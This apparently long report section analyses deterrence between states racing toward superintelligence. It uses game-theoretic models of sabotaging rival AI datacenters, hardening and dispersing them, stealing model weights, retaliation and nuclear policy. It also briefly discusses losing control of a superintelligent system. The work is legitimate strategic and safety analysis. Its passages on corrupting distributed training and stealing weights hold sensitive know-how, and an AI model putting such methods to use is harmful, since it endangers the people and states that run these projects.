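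Suppose the rival has a 30 percent chance of finding a shared flaw that lets it stop every site at once, and otherwise attacks the five sites separately as before. Its chance of stopping a project that needs only two sites rises from 53 to 67 percent, enough to restore deterrence at the baseline risk of war. A leader that relies on dispersal for protection therefore has to vary its software, suppliers and power sources as well as its locations, which costs money and makes the sites harder to run together.

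Dispersal also gives an intruder more places to break in. A saboteur who gets into one site could send corrupted updates to the rest. The organizers of Covenant-72B faced a similar risk because they let strangers take part. They tested a sample of contributions to see whether each improved the model, and scaled all contributions so that no single one could dominate the average. These measures would make crude tampering harder, but an intelligence agency would probably be more careful than a participant trying to collect a reward without doing the work.

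### Hiding sites and burying them

A leader can also lower a rival's odds of disabling each site. If the rival has a 57 percent chance of finding each site and disables 70 percent of those it finds, it disables any given site about 40 percent of the time. It then stops a project that needs three of its five sites only 32 percent of the time, and no level of war risk makes the threat of sabotage work.

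Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite images make undeclared datacenters easy to detect, which is plausible for the largest ones. Epoch AI finds sites using satellite images, permits and company announcements, but it warns that those below about 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power. A leader would need at least 11 sites that small to match New Carlisle. A national intelligence service would presumably find more than a research organization does, but it would also be looking for sites that someone was trying to hide.

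Burying a datacenter protects it from missiles even if everyone knows where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this close to infeasible. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a serious engineering problem, and expanding it tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still reach the datacenter, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten the leading state's other assets.

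Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A state that expected lasting dominance might well spend several hundred billion dollars to get it. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an underground site that took three to five times as long could take up to six to ten years. At the recent rate of growth, the largest site above ground becomes about 11 times as powerful every two years. That rate may not last, but a leader that put its main project underground would risk having it be obsolete by the time it was finished.

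A long construction period also gives rivals time to object. Adam Khoja, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that a rival could threaten to attack any large underground datacenter the leader tried to build. Such a site would be easier to recognize than an intelligence recursion, and it would be vulnerable until it was finished. But the rival would have to risk war over a datacenter that had not yet been used to train anything, and the leader could say it was meant to protect ordinary military computing.

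### An agreement to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposed agreement to leave datacenters vulnerable on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defenses against each other's missiles. By remaining open to retaliation, each side reassured the other that it did not plan to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues think similar "formal understandings" about datacenters would be useful even if burying a datacenter makes no practical sense, because a rumor that a rival was doing so could cause alarm.

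The comparison works fairly well for underground datacenters, which have few innocent uses and take years to build, but less well for dispersal. Google's researchers developed their method to cope with broken chips and slow connections, and to use spare computing power in distant places. They expect this kind of training to become necessary as companies spread their work across more locations. A project could therefore become much harder to sabotage without anyone intending to protect it. An agreement against fortification would then have to stop companies from using a cheaper and more reliable way to train models, and inspectors would have to check how the companies' software worked as well as where their buildings were.

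States would also have to keep wanting the agreement. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defenses. A state leading in AI would have a much stronger reason to leave if it believed it was close to a decisive advantage.

### If only missiles would work

*Against racing to AGI* argues that hardening could be dangerous if it only partly succeeds. State-backed AI projects will probably have much better security than today's companies, and they could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. If the milder methods stopped working, a rival could threaten only missile strikes. A mistaken belief about what was happening in one datacenter might then lead to an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The paper adds that even states at war have carried out few cyberattacks with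 very large effects, so the milder methods may already be weak.

In the baseline game, a missile strike that is certain to stop the project is worthwhile for the rival only if the risk of war is below 19 percent. Many governments would expect bombing another great power to carry a higher risk. Their threat would be a bluff, and hardening would free the leader to race. But a rival that expected to lose 300 from the leader's dominance, instead of 100, would accept a risk of up to 59 percent. Its threat would be believable and would deter the leader, but a false alarm could easily start a war. Hardening against cyberattack therefore either defeats the threat or makes its failures far more dangerous, depending on how much the rival fears the leader's dominance.

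Delaney sets out what the United States might do under each of two opposed preferences. The table groups his suggestions by subject.

| | If MAIM is better than an American race | If an American race is better than MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Building and protecting AI projects | Put datacenters in remote places and stop short of the highest level of computer security | Harden datacenters in advance and invest in distributed training |
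| What China should believe | Racing to superintelligence is dangerous | The United States does not plan to use its advantage to crush China |
| Preparing for a crisis | Draw up plans for halting a rival's project | Commit to severe retaliation for any maiming attack |

A country that hardens its datacenters gives its rival a reason to attack before the work is complete, but one that races ahead with exposed datacenters also invites attack. A government may still harden some datacenters and leave others exposed, because different agencies and companies make these decisions for different reasons.

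### What weak security exposes

Delaney advises stopping short of the highest level on a five-level security scale. According to *Against racing to AGI*, most observers place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the top levels would take far more than a few months to reach. Staying at a lower level keeps a project exposed to rivals, but it also leaves the model's weights easier to steal, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The thief could be a rival hoping to catch up, a criminal group, or a state outside the standoff.

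Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for weights as part of their plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. They also observe that a spy at most companies needs only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to follow an AI project, and others besides responsible governments could use the same flaw. Spreading a project out can add to the problem, since every group holds a complete copy of the model in both Google's method and Covenant-72B. Agora avoids this by giving each participant only one part of the model.

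A state could try to prevent theft while still allowing sabotage. It could guard the weights closely but leave power lines and cooling equipment exposed, so that a rival could stop a datacenter without getting into its computers. But the same security would rule out quiet tampering with training, the mildest form of sabotage on the escalation ladder, so the rival would have to begin with an attack that everyone could see.

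## How much the first to succeed would gain

The leader, a thief and a saboteur all act on an estimate of what superintelligence would be worth to the state that gets it first. The baseline game sets the leader's prize and the rival's loss at 100 each, a fifth of the loss from war. Both numbers are guesses because nobody has built superintelligence, and different guesses can change whether the threat of sabotage works.

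### A larger prize tempts one side and alarms the other

The more power superintelligence would give its owner, the stronger the rival's reason to sabotage the project and the leader's reason to race despite the threat. The table changes only the stakes and keeps detection, sabotage and the losses from war at their baseline values.

| Leader's prize | Rival's loss | Leader holds back if the risk of war is above | Rival attacks if the risk of war is below | Can the threat deter? |
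|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.25% | 6% | Yes |
| 100 | 100 | 9.75% | 13% | Yes |
| 200 | 200 | 20.75% | 27% | Yes |
| 200 | 100 | 20.75% | 13% | No |
| 100 | 200 | 9.75% | 27% | Yes |

When both stakes double, deterrence is still possible, but it requires about twice the risk of war. At the baseline risk of 12 percent, the leader now expects to gain 35 from racing, so it races. The rival expects to lose 125 if it attacks and 200 if it does nothing, so it attacks. To deter the leader, the rival would have to threaten a more dangerous step on the escalation ladder.

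Doubling only the leader's prize makes deterrence impossible, because the leader then accepts any risk of war below about 21 percent and the rival won't run a risk above 13 percent. Even a smaller increase can be enough. At the baseline risk, with the rival's loss at 100, the threat fails once the leader's prize is above about 120.

The leader's prize and the rival's loss can differ in size because they consist partly of different things. New medicines and faster economic growth would add to the leader's prize without doing the rival much harm. Military domination would harm the rival greatly, but a leader that only wants to be safe might not value domination much as an end in itself. The threat of sabotage works best when the leader has little to gain from dominance and the rival has a lot to lose. Each government acts on its own beliefs, so if one expects dominance to matter more than the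 other does, the effect is the same as if the stakes really differed.

### How a short lead could become decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to leap forward so quickly that rivals could not keep up with projects of their own. The new capability would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

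An intelligence recursion could meet the condition about speed. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, about the lead Wildeford and Delaney estimated the United States had over China in 2025, and a recursion makes its research ten times as fast. In the six months the rival needs to reach the same starting point, the leader makes five years' worth of ordinary progress. If the rival then starts an equally fast recursion, it is still only six months behind in time, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. A recursion that doubled the speed of research would turn the same lead into one year's worth of progress, which is useful but far less frightening.

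Some forecasts do imply a tenfold acceleration in technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites two sources. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling AI up without an agreement to slow down. The other source is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half of those asked the question thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, though none of them had seen AI that capable.

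### Reasons to expect a smaller prize

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any state would pull far enough ahead to dominate the others if progress is gradual. They expect the benefits to spread across borders, so a state could stay competitive without leading in the technology. The losing states would also see the outcome coming and could interfere early. Skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. For example, a better design for missile defense is worth little until someone builds the interceptors.

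Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures to protect submarines and mobile missile launchers could be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. They also cite suggestions that advanced AI might make nuclear forces easier to protect. Others object that people cannot judge what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal, just as gorillas could not have predicted how humans would defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, including confidence that a disarming strike would succeed. In a crisis, a government that merely suspected its weapons were vulnerable might be quicker to use them.

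If nuclear deterrence survived the arrival of superintelligence, the rival would lose less than the leader gained. Suppose superintelligence brought the leader wealth worth 60 and cost the rival 20. The rival would attack only if the risk of war were below 1.8 percent, and the leader would hold back only if that risk were above about 5.4 percent. The threat of sabotage would so fail to deter the leader, but the rival would have much less to fear from the leader's success.

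Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could also close much of the gap at very little cost by stealing the model's weights. They point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Strict security could backfire, because bringing the work together in one guarded place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

In the baseline game, the rival can steal the model instead of sabotaging the project. Suppose it has an even chance of doing so in time to cancel the leader's advantage. The leader's prize and the rival's loss then average 50 each. At a 12 percent risk of war, the rival expects to lose 80 if it attacks and 50 if it relies on its spies, so it leaves the project alone and the leader races. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a dilemma for an American project, which either leaks and lets adversaries keep pace or stays secure and risks being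 attacked.

Stealing the leader's model helps a rival most when the leader's project is slow, which is also when a lead is worth least. If the leader's research is running at ten times the ordinary speed, a model stolen a month ago is out of date by ten months of ordinary progress. The thief must also use the model to run a recursion of its own. A rival that expected a fast recursion would therefore be unwise to count on theft, and would still have a reason to attack.

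### Evidence from 2026 on acceleration

By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing a great deal of AI research, but there was little sign yet that a short lead was becoming decisive. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. A month later, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development.

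These findings are compatible because the tasks that still depend on people limit how much automation speeds up the whole job. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helped with most of the remaining work.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about a company's assessment of its own research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model.

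*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing effects on AI progress. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find still better algorithms. But new ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress speeds up by itself only if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate at which further improvements arrive by more than 1 percent. If the effect is smaller, growth slows unless companies keep adding researchers or chips.

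Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models on a common scale. They calculate that the loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The loop would then have about three-fifths of the strength it needs, and it has been getting stronger.

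They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its inputs are weak. In surveys, technical workers put the productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of roughly four times with one of its models. Both figures are people's impressions of their own work. The calculation also depends on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI researchers, and the companies publish almost nothing about that.

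The analysis also gives reason to doubt that crossing the proposal's main red line would bring a decisive advantage. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI able to do all AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion, though some writers assume it would. Ideas could become too hard to find, or the AI researchers could run short of computing power for experiments. The acceleration might also be narrow, with AI improving quickly at writing algorithms and much more slowly at tasks that matter to an economy or an army. A leader could therefore start a full recursion and gain less from it than its rivals feared.

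But the rival has to choose its threat before it knows how much being first is worth. If being first is worth only 50 today, a threat with a 5 percent risk of war is enough to deter the leader. If the loop then becomes self-sustaining and the value of being first rises to 200, the leader can expect to gain 63 from racing despite the same threat. The rival would have to find a harsher threat and make it believable just as events were speeding up.

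### Racing into a losing gamble

Three formal models give different answers to the question of whether states would race for a prize that might also destroy them. The bleakest answer comes from Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which two states are building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and each chooses when to deploy it. The AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. The chance that it does what its makers intend is *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If either state's system goes wrong, each state loses *D*.

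Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything. The state that deploys first can then expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*. A state prefers to go first whenever its payoff from doing so is the larger of the two. The term for the catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

*V* > *I*/*π*.

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out. It does matter to whether deployment is a good bet. The first state's payoff is positive only if

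*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Between these two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

Suppose deployment costs 5, the system has an 85 percent chance of being safe, and each state would lose 500 in a catastrophe. States would deploy once AGI was worth about 6, although the first to deploy would expect a net loss until AGI was worth about 94. If it were worth 50, the first state could expect −37.5 and the other −75, so each would rather go first. If each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, states would still deploy at about 6, but the suicide region, where they deploy despite expecting a loss, would extend to about 182.

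Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state strikes first only if the value of victory exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Here *π* is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the loss if the strike fails and brings retaliation, and *I* is the outlay. The formula is the same as the one for the upper edge of the suicide region. With the same numbers, victory must be worth about 94 to justify a strike. That threshold rises to about 182 if *D* doubles, or to 4,550 if the strike instead has only a 10 percent chance of success. The potential loss restrains a nuclear power because it can avoid the disaster by not striking, whereas a state that waits in the AGI race remains exposed to its rival's mistake.

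Tan's result depends on the assumption that whatever a given state does, someone will deploy soon and just as unsafely. Tan compares going first only with going second, not with a world in which nobody deploys.

### Adding sabotage to Tan's race

Tan argues that nothing like a nuclear second strike could threaten a state that had successfully deployed AGI. The model leaves out sabotage before deployment, which MAIM relies on. If sabotage is possible, a state that waits can still act against its rival's project, and holding back can make both states safer.

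In the two-sided version of the baseline game, if both states race and each tries to sabotage the other, the chance that at least one project survives is about 69 percent. If only one races, the chance is 44 percent. A state that holds back therefore reduces the danger of a catastrophe, so the cost of the catastrophe no longer cancels out when comparing racing with holding back.

Suppose the first project to finish also has a 5 percent chance of turning catastrophic, with a loss of 500 for each state. Holding back then leaves a state facing a racing rival almost 13 points better off than racing would, compared with about 4 points without this danger. The danger also makes deterrence easier in the case where only one state can race. On average, it lowers the leader's prize from 100 to 70 and raises the rival's loss from 100 to 120, so the threat deters at any risk of war between about 6.5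 and 16 percent, compared with 9.75 to 13 percent in the baseline.

This holds only if sabotage is reasonably reliable. If it almost never worked, someone would nearly always finish, and the states would again face Tan's race.

Tan also considers a state that believes its safety methods are better than its rival's. Such a state sees an extra gain in going first, because it thinks its own system is less likely to cause a catastrophe. If it puts its chance of success five percentage points above its rival's, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, the extra gain is 25. A greater fear of catastrophe then makes the state race harder. But the same belief is also a reason to sabotage the rival's project, which states in Tan's model cannot do.

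Tan expects good monitoring to calm both sides while neither is close to deployment, since each can see that it has time. Near the end of the race, though, transparency could be dangerous, because a state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Under MAIM, that state could sabotage its rival instead, if it still had time to attack.

### When pausing serves a state's own interest

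In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A pausing state takes every precaution, while a racing state accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to move faster. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first.

A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* ranges from 0, when the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, when the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than the value of winning. The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether the state that finishes first was racing or pausing.

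If the other state is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

*C* > (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>)*q* − 1.

If the other state is racing, a state does best to pause only when

*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)*q* − 1.

In both formulas, *q* is the other state's chance of winning if both pause, and *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chances. *B* is smaller when what it takes to build superintelligence is more uncertain, because extra speed then matters less. The table gives the thresholds for two evenly matched states, so *q* is one half.

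| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses and *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races and *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between those two values, each pauses only if it expects the other to. If the winner gained no advantage, pausing would always be the better choice, so Roussel and colleagues' results depend on how much the first to succeed would gain.

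In an uneven race, a frontrunner that pauses can give the laggard a better chance of overtaking it. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause, the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a win is good. The frontrunner then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. With the frontrunner paused, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if it also pauses and 38 percent if it races, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

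Here the state that is ahead would threaten sabotage. Racing is only slightly better for the laggard than pausing, because racing may end in catastrophe even if nobody interferes, and the laggard keeps a fair chance of winning if it pauses. The frontrunner could therefore deter it by stopping about one attempt in five, even with no risk of war. In the baseline game, denial alone had to stop 95 percent of bids. The model thus supports the idea that threats work better against states that have something to lose by racing.

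Roussel and colleagues think states may be moving toward a pause. They say people see loss of control as more costly than they used to, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but *C* measures the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. A government that comes to believe superintelligence is close may raise its estimates of both, which could leave it as willing to race as before.

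### Why the reasons for racing are also reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of those who want the United States to race and ask what follows from them. These premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not argue about how likely such an advantage is.

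If both are true, a state that races faces three dangers. Its rivals will see its project as a threat to their existence and may attack. If it escapes attack, it may lose control of the system, because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat the strongest armies would be especially dangerous to its makers. If the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

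Katzke and Futerman allow three cases in which a race would not carry a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and there would be no threat of their getting there first. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race is very close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

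In Katzke and Futerman's game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

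The one-in-nine figure depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which they chose as an illustration. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival wouldn't race before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no amount of trust would help. The dangers they describe are good reasons to think the payoff from racing alone is low, but a government confident in its engineers and air defenses might still put it much higher.

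In their own example of this, the United States is 90 percent sure it can control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it races, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent one. An agreement would change this decision only if it lowered the estimate for China below 10 percent.

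They also assume that states want security and have no wish to dominate. A state then gains little by racing alone but loses a lot by being left behind. These conditions make threats of sabotage most effective in the baseline game. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake would be harder to deter and to reach an agreement with.

### Where the models conflict

In Tan's model, a worse potential catastrophe never delays deployment, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model, a bad enough one makes both states pause. For Katzke and Futerman, the danger makes mutual restraint by far the best outcome, though each state still has to trust the other. The results differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what will happen if one state holds back.

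| Model | What a state expects if it holds back | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Its rival deploys, and the risk is the same | No effect on when states deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues | It may still win, and the risk falls if it does | Makes pausing more attractive |
| Katzke and Futerman | Its rival may hold back too, so that nobody builds superintelligence | Makes restraint more attractive if each trusts the other |

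Tan's extension to states with different safety methods confirms this. Once the risk depends on who deploys, the severity of a catastrophe matters again, even in Tan's model. There it pushes states toward racing, because a careful state can lower the risk only by going first. In Roussel and colleagues' model it pushes them toward pausing, because a careful state lowers the risk by going more slowly.

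The models may also apply to different stages of the same race. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by RAND, in which cooperation becomes stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. The states in that model have not yet decided whether to race, while those in Tan's are already racing and treat each other's progress as given. A threat of sabotage is most likely to work in the earlier stage, when a state can still believe that its own restraint would leave the world without a superintelligence. Once each government is sure that the other will deploy within weeks, an attack has to succeed almost at once, and the threat of one gives neither much reason to stop.

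## Whether the threat would be carried out and how the target would respond

The baseline game ends with the rival's attempt at sabotage, which leads to war 12 percent of the time. In reality, the leader would then have to decide how to respond. A rival that expects severe retaliation may never attempt sabotage, and a leader that knows this can race safely.

### Adding the leader's response

Suppose that after a maiming attack the leader can either retaliate or accept what has happened. Retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack on the rival's power grid, directly lowers the rival's payoff by 20 and the leader's by 10. It also raises the risk of war by 5 percentage points, which lowers each state's expected payoff by another 25. In total, retaliation lowers the rival's expected payoff by 45 and the leader's by 35. The maiming attack carries its own 12 percent risk of war whether or not the leader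 retaliates.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last decision. A leader that is free to choose accepts the attack, because retaliating would lower its payoff by 35 and would not bring back its project. The rival can predict this, so once it has detected a bid, it expects −95 from sabotage and −100 from doing nothing, as in the baseline, and would attack. The leader can predict that response and expects −9 from racing, so it holds back.

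Now suppose the leader has committed itself to retaliate, for example by giving its commanders standing orders that it cannot easily withdraw. The rival expects −140 from sabotage, so it leaves the project alone. The leader races, gets 95, and never has to retaliate. A threat of much milder retaliation would also have deterred the rival, because without the pledge it preferred sabotage by only 5 points. A pledge that raised the risk of war from 12 percent to just over 13 would have been enough.

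The leader does not need to be sure that its pledge will work. Racing is worth 95 to the leader if the rival backs down, and −37 if the rival attacks anyway and the leader retaliates. The leader therefore gains on average from racing if it thinks there is more than a 28 percent chance that the rival will back down.

But the rival can also commit itself. If the leader knows that the rival will sabotage any bid it detects, whatever the consequences, the leader is better off holding back, even if it has made a pledge of its own. The advantage goes to the state that commits first and convinces the other. If both commit and each expects the other to give way, the leader races, the rival attacks if it detects the bid, and the chance of war is nearly 14 percent.

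Such a pledge would be hard to keep, because even after losing its datacenters, a government's payoff would be 35 higher if it broke its word. It would have more reason to retaliate if the sabotage had only delayed its project, because retaliation might protect the next attempt. A bid that goes ahead without sabotage is worth 95, so retaliation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of one by more than about 37 percentage points. Public anger could also lead the government to retaliate without having promised to, if accepting an attack would lower its payoff by more than 35 through lost standing at home.

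Delaney thinks the United States would more likely accept. He expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and he points out that the government could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries. But hawks might prevail because giving way would look weak. Delaney also expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, whereas a settlement would be easier if China offered to slow down too.

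A leader that could absorb an attack would also have more time to choose how to respond. In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller explains that "rideout" in nuclear strategy meant being resilient enough not to have to respond right away.

### A war that neither government chooses

Neither government in the game would decide to start a war. A leader that went to war after losing its project would lose another 500 and still have no project. If war could come only from a deliberate decision, the risk would be zero instead of 12 percent, and the rival could not use that risk to deter anyone.

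Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is a way around this problem. The rival chooses how large a risk of war to create, and after that neither side fully controls what happens. For example, an attack on a datacenter's power supply might also black out a nearby air base, and officers there might mistake the blackout for the start of a larger attack. Or the two governments might respond to each other a little more harshly each time until neither can back down.

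The table shows what the leader does with and without this uncontrolled risk. The retaliation is the same as before.

| | Leader would accept sabotage | Leader has bound itself to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of war unless the leader retaliates | Rival sabotages; leader races anyway and expects 39 | Rival sabotages; leader races anyway and expects 11 |
| Sabotage carries a 12% risk of war | Rival would sabotage; leader holds back and gets 0 | Rival does nothing; leader races and gets 95 |

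Without the uncontrolled risk of war, the leader races in both cases, because at worst it can expect to lose its project somewhat more than half the time. With that risk, the rival can deter the leader, but the leader can also deter the rival with a fairly mild pledge, since both threats rely on the same fear of war.

Governments have some influence over the risk that an attack leads to war. A rival can choose milder methods, and a leader can build its datacenters far from cities and military bases. But several of the safety measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would also weaken deterrence, because an attack is less frightening when it is less likely to lead to war. If the measures reduced the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent, the leader in the baseline game would race. The rival would then have to threaten a harsher step on the escalation ladder to restore deterrence, which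 would undo part of the gain in safety.

### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM's threats. A state that wants to sabotage an American project must consider what the United States would do in return. They point out that the first Trump administration, in its 2018 statement of nuclear policy (the Nuclear Posture Review), said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

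This is a fair interpretation of the policy, but the key passage does not mention cyberattacks. Under the wording quoted by NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". These include attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, so a cyberattack could qualify if it did enough damage. Defense News' *Yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) drew the same conclusion, although two of the review's main authors told reporters that the review did not change when a president might order a nuclear strike. In a briefing published by the U.S. Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, an official also presented the wording as a clarification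 of long-standing policy, but NTI's analysis called the new sentences unprecedented.

The policy is still in force. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Biden administration's 2022 review also allowed a nuclear response to non-nuclear strategic attacks, and that Pentagon officials confirmed in August 2026 that declared policy would not change. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had told senators in March that the 2018 policy was "very good" (*US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

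Datacenters are arguably civilian infrastructure, so firing missiles at several of them might well count as a strategic attack, but quietly tampering with a training run almost certainly would not. The policy therefore discourages the upper steps of the escalation ladder more than the lower ones. It also describes only what a president might consider, without committing to any response.

A small chance of a nuclear response could still deter the rival. If it would lose 10,000 points in a nuclear strike, a one in 2,000 chance of a strike would cancel the 5 points by which it prefers sabotage in the baseline. A rival that expected to lose 300 points from the leader's success, instead of 100, would accept much more risk and would attack unless the chance of a nuclear strike was above about 1.5 percent.

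If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that such threats have protected the American power grid, this also counts against MAIM, because MAIM might require a rival to carry out a major cyberattack on American infrastructure.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to accept mutual vulnerability by committing to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardening its AI projects, and keeping rivals uncertain about their progress. Suppose that, in the three-move game, hardening lowers an attack's chance of success from 70 to 50 percent and the pledged retaliation is the limited kind described above. The table shows how much the rival would have to fear the leader's success before it attacked a bid it had detected.

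| Leader's preparations | Rival attacks if its loss would be above |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| Hardening only | 130 |
| Pledged retaliation only | 157 |
| Both | 220 |

The two measures together protect the leader better than either alone, but only against a rival that isn't too frightened. If the rival's loss were 250, it would attack despite both. The leader could then expect −21 from racing, and the chance of war would be nearly 14 percent. A leader that underestimated its rival's fear would therefore risk provoking an attack that it had promised to answer by escalating.

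Wildeford and Delaney admit that the strategy is risky, but they think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without agreed red lines and escalation ladders. They also think it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which is what would frighten China most.

### Convincing the leader

The analysis so far has assumed that the leader knows what the rival would do. In practice, the leader would have to guess. In the baseline, racing is worth 95 to the leader if the rival leaves the project alone and −9 if the rival tries to sabotage any bid it detects. The leader therefore holds back only if it thinks the rival is more than 91 percent likely to have a policy of sabotage.

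A rival would have trouble inspiring that much confidence with words. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff. No government appears to have publicly declared that it would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The closest thing to such a declaration is the American nuclear policy, which threatens a possible saboteur.

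Hendrycks and Khoja rely instead on the escalation ladder, in which early, mild sabotage shows the rival's resolve. Sabotage is more convincing than a statement because the rival must give something up to carry it out, and the rival does not have to go straight from threats to missile strikes.

How convincing covert tampering is as a warning depends on whether a bluffing rival would do it too. Suppose the leader is 60 percent sure that the rival would sabotage a full bid, and then discovers tampering. If a determined rival always gives this warning, the leader's confidence rises above 91 percent only if a bluffing rival would give it less than about 14 percent of the time. Mild tampering, with a direct loss of 1 and a 1 percent risk of war, lowers the rival's payoff by only 6. A bluffing rival would readily accept that for a modest chance of stopping a project that threatens it with a loss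 of 100. Riskier sabotage would be better evidence of resolve, but it might also start the war that both sides want to avoid.

Escalating step by step also takes time. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a model in which punishment becomes less effective as states come to believe that artificial general intelligence is near, because little time remains to punish anyone. A rival that wants to start with mild measures therefore has to start early, when its evidence of a bid for dominance is weakest.

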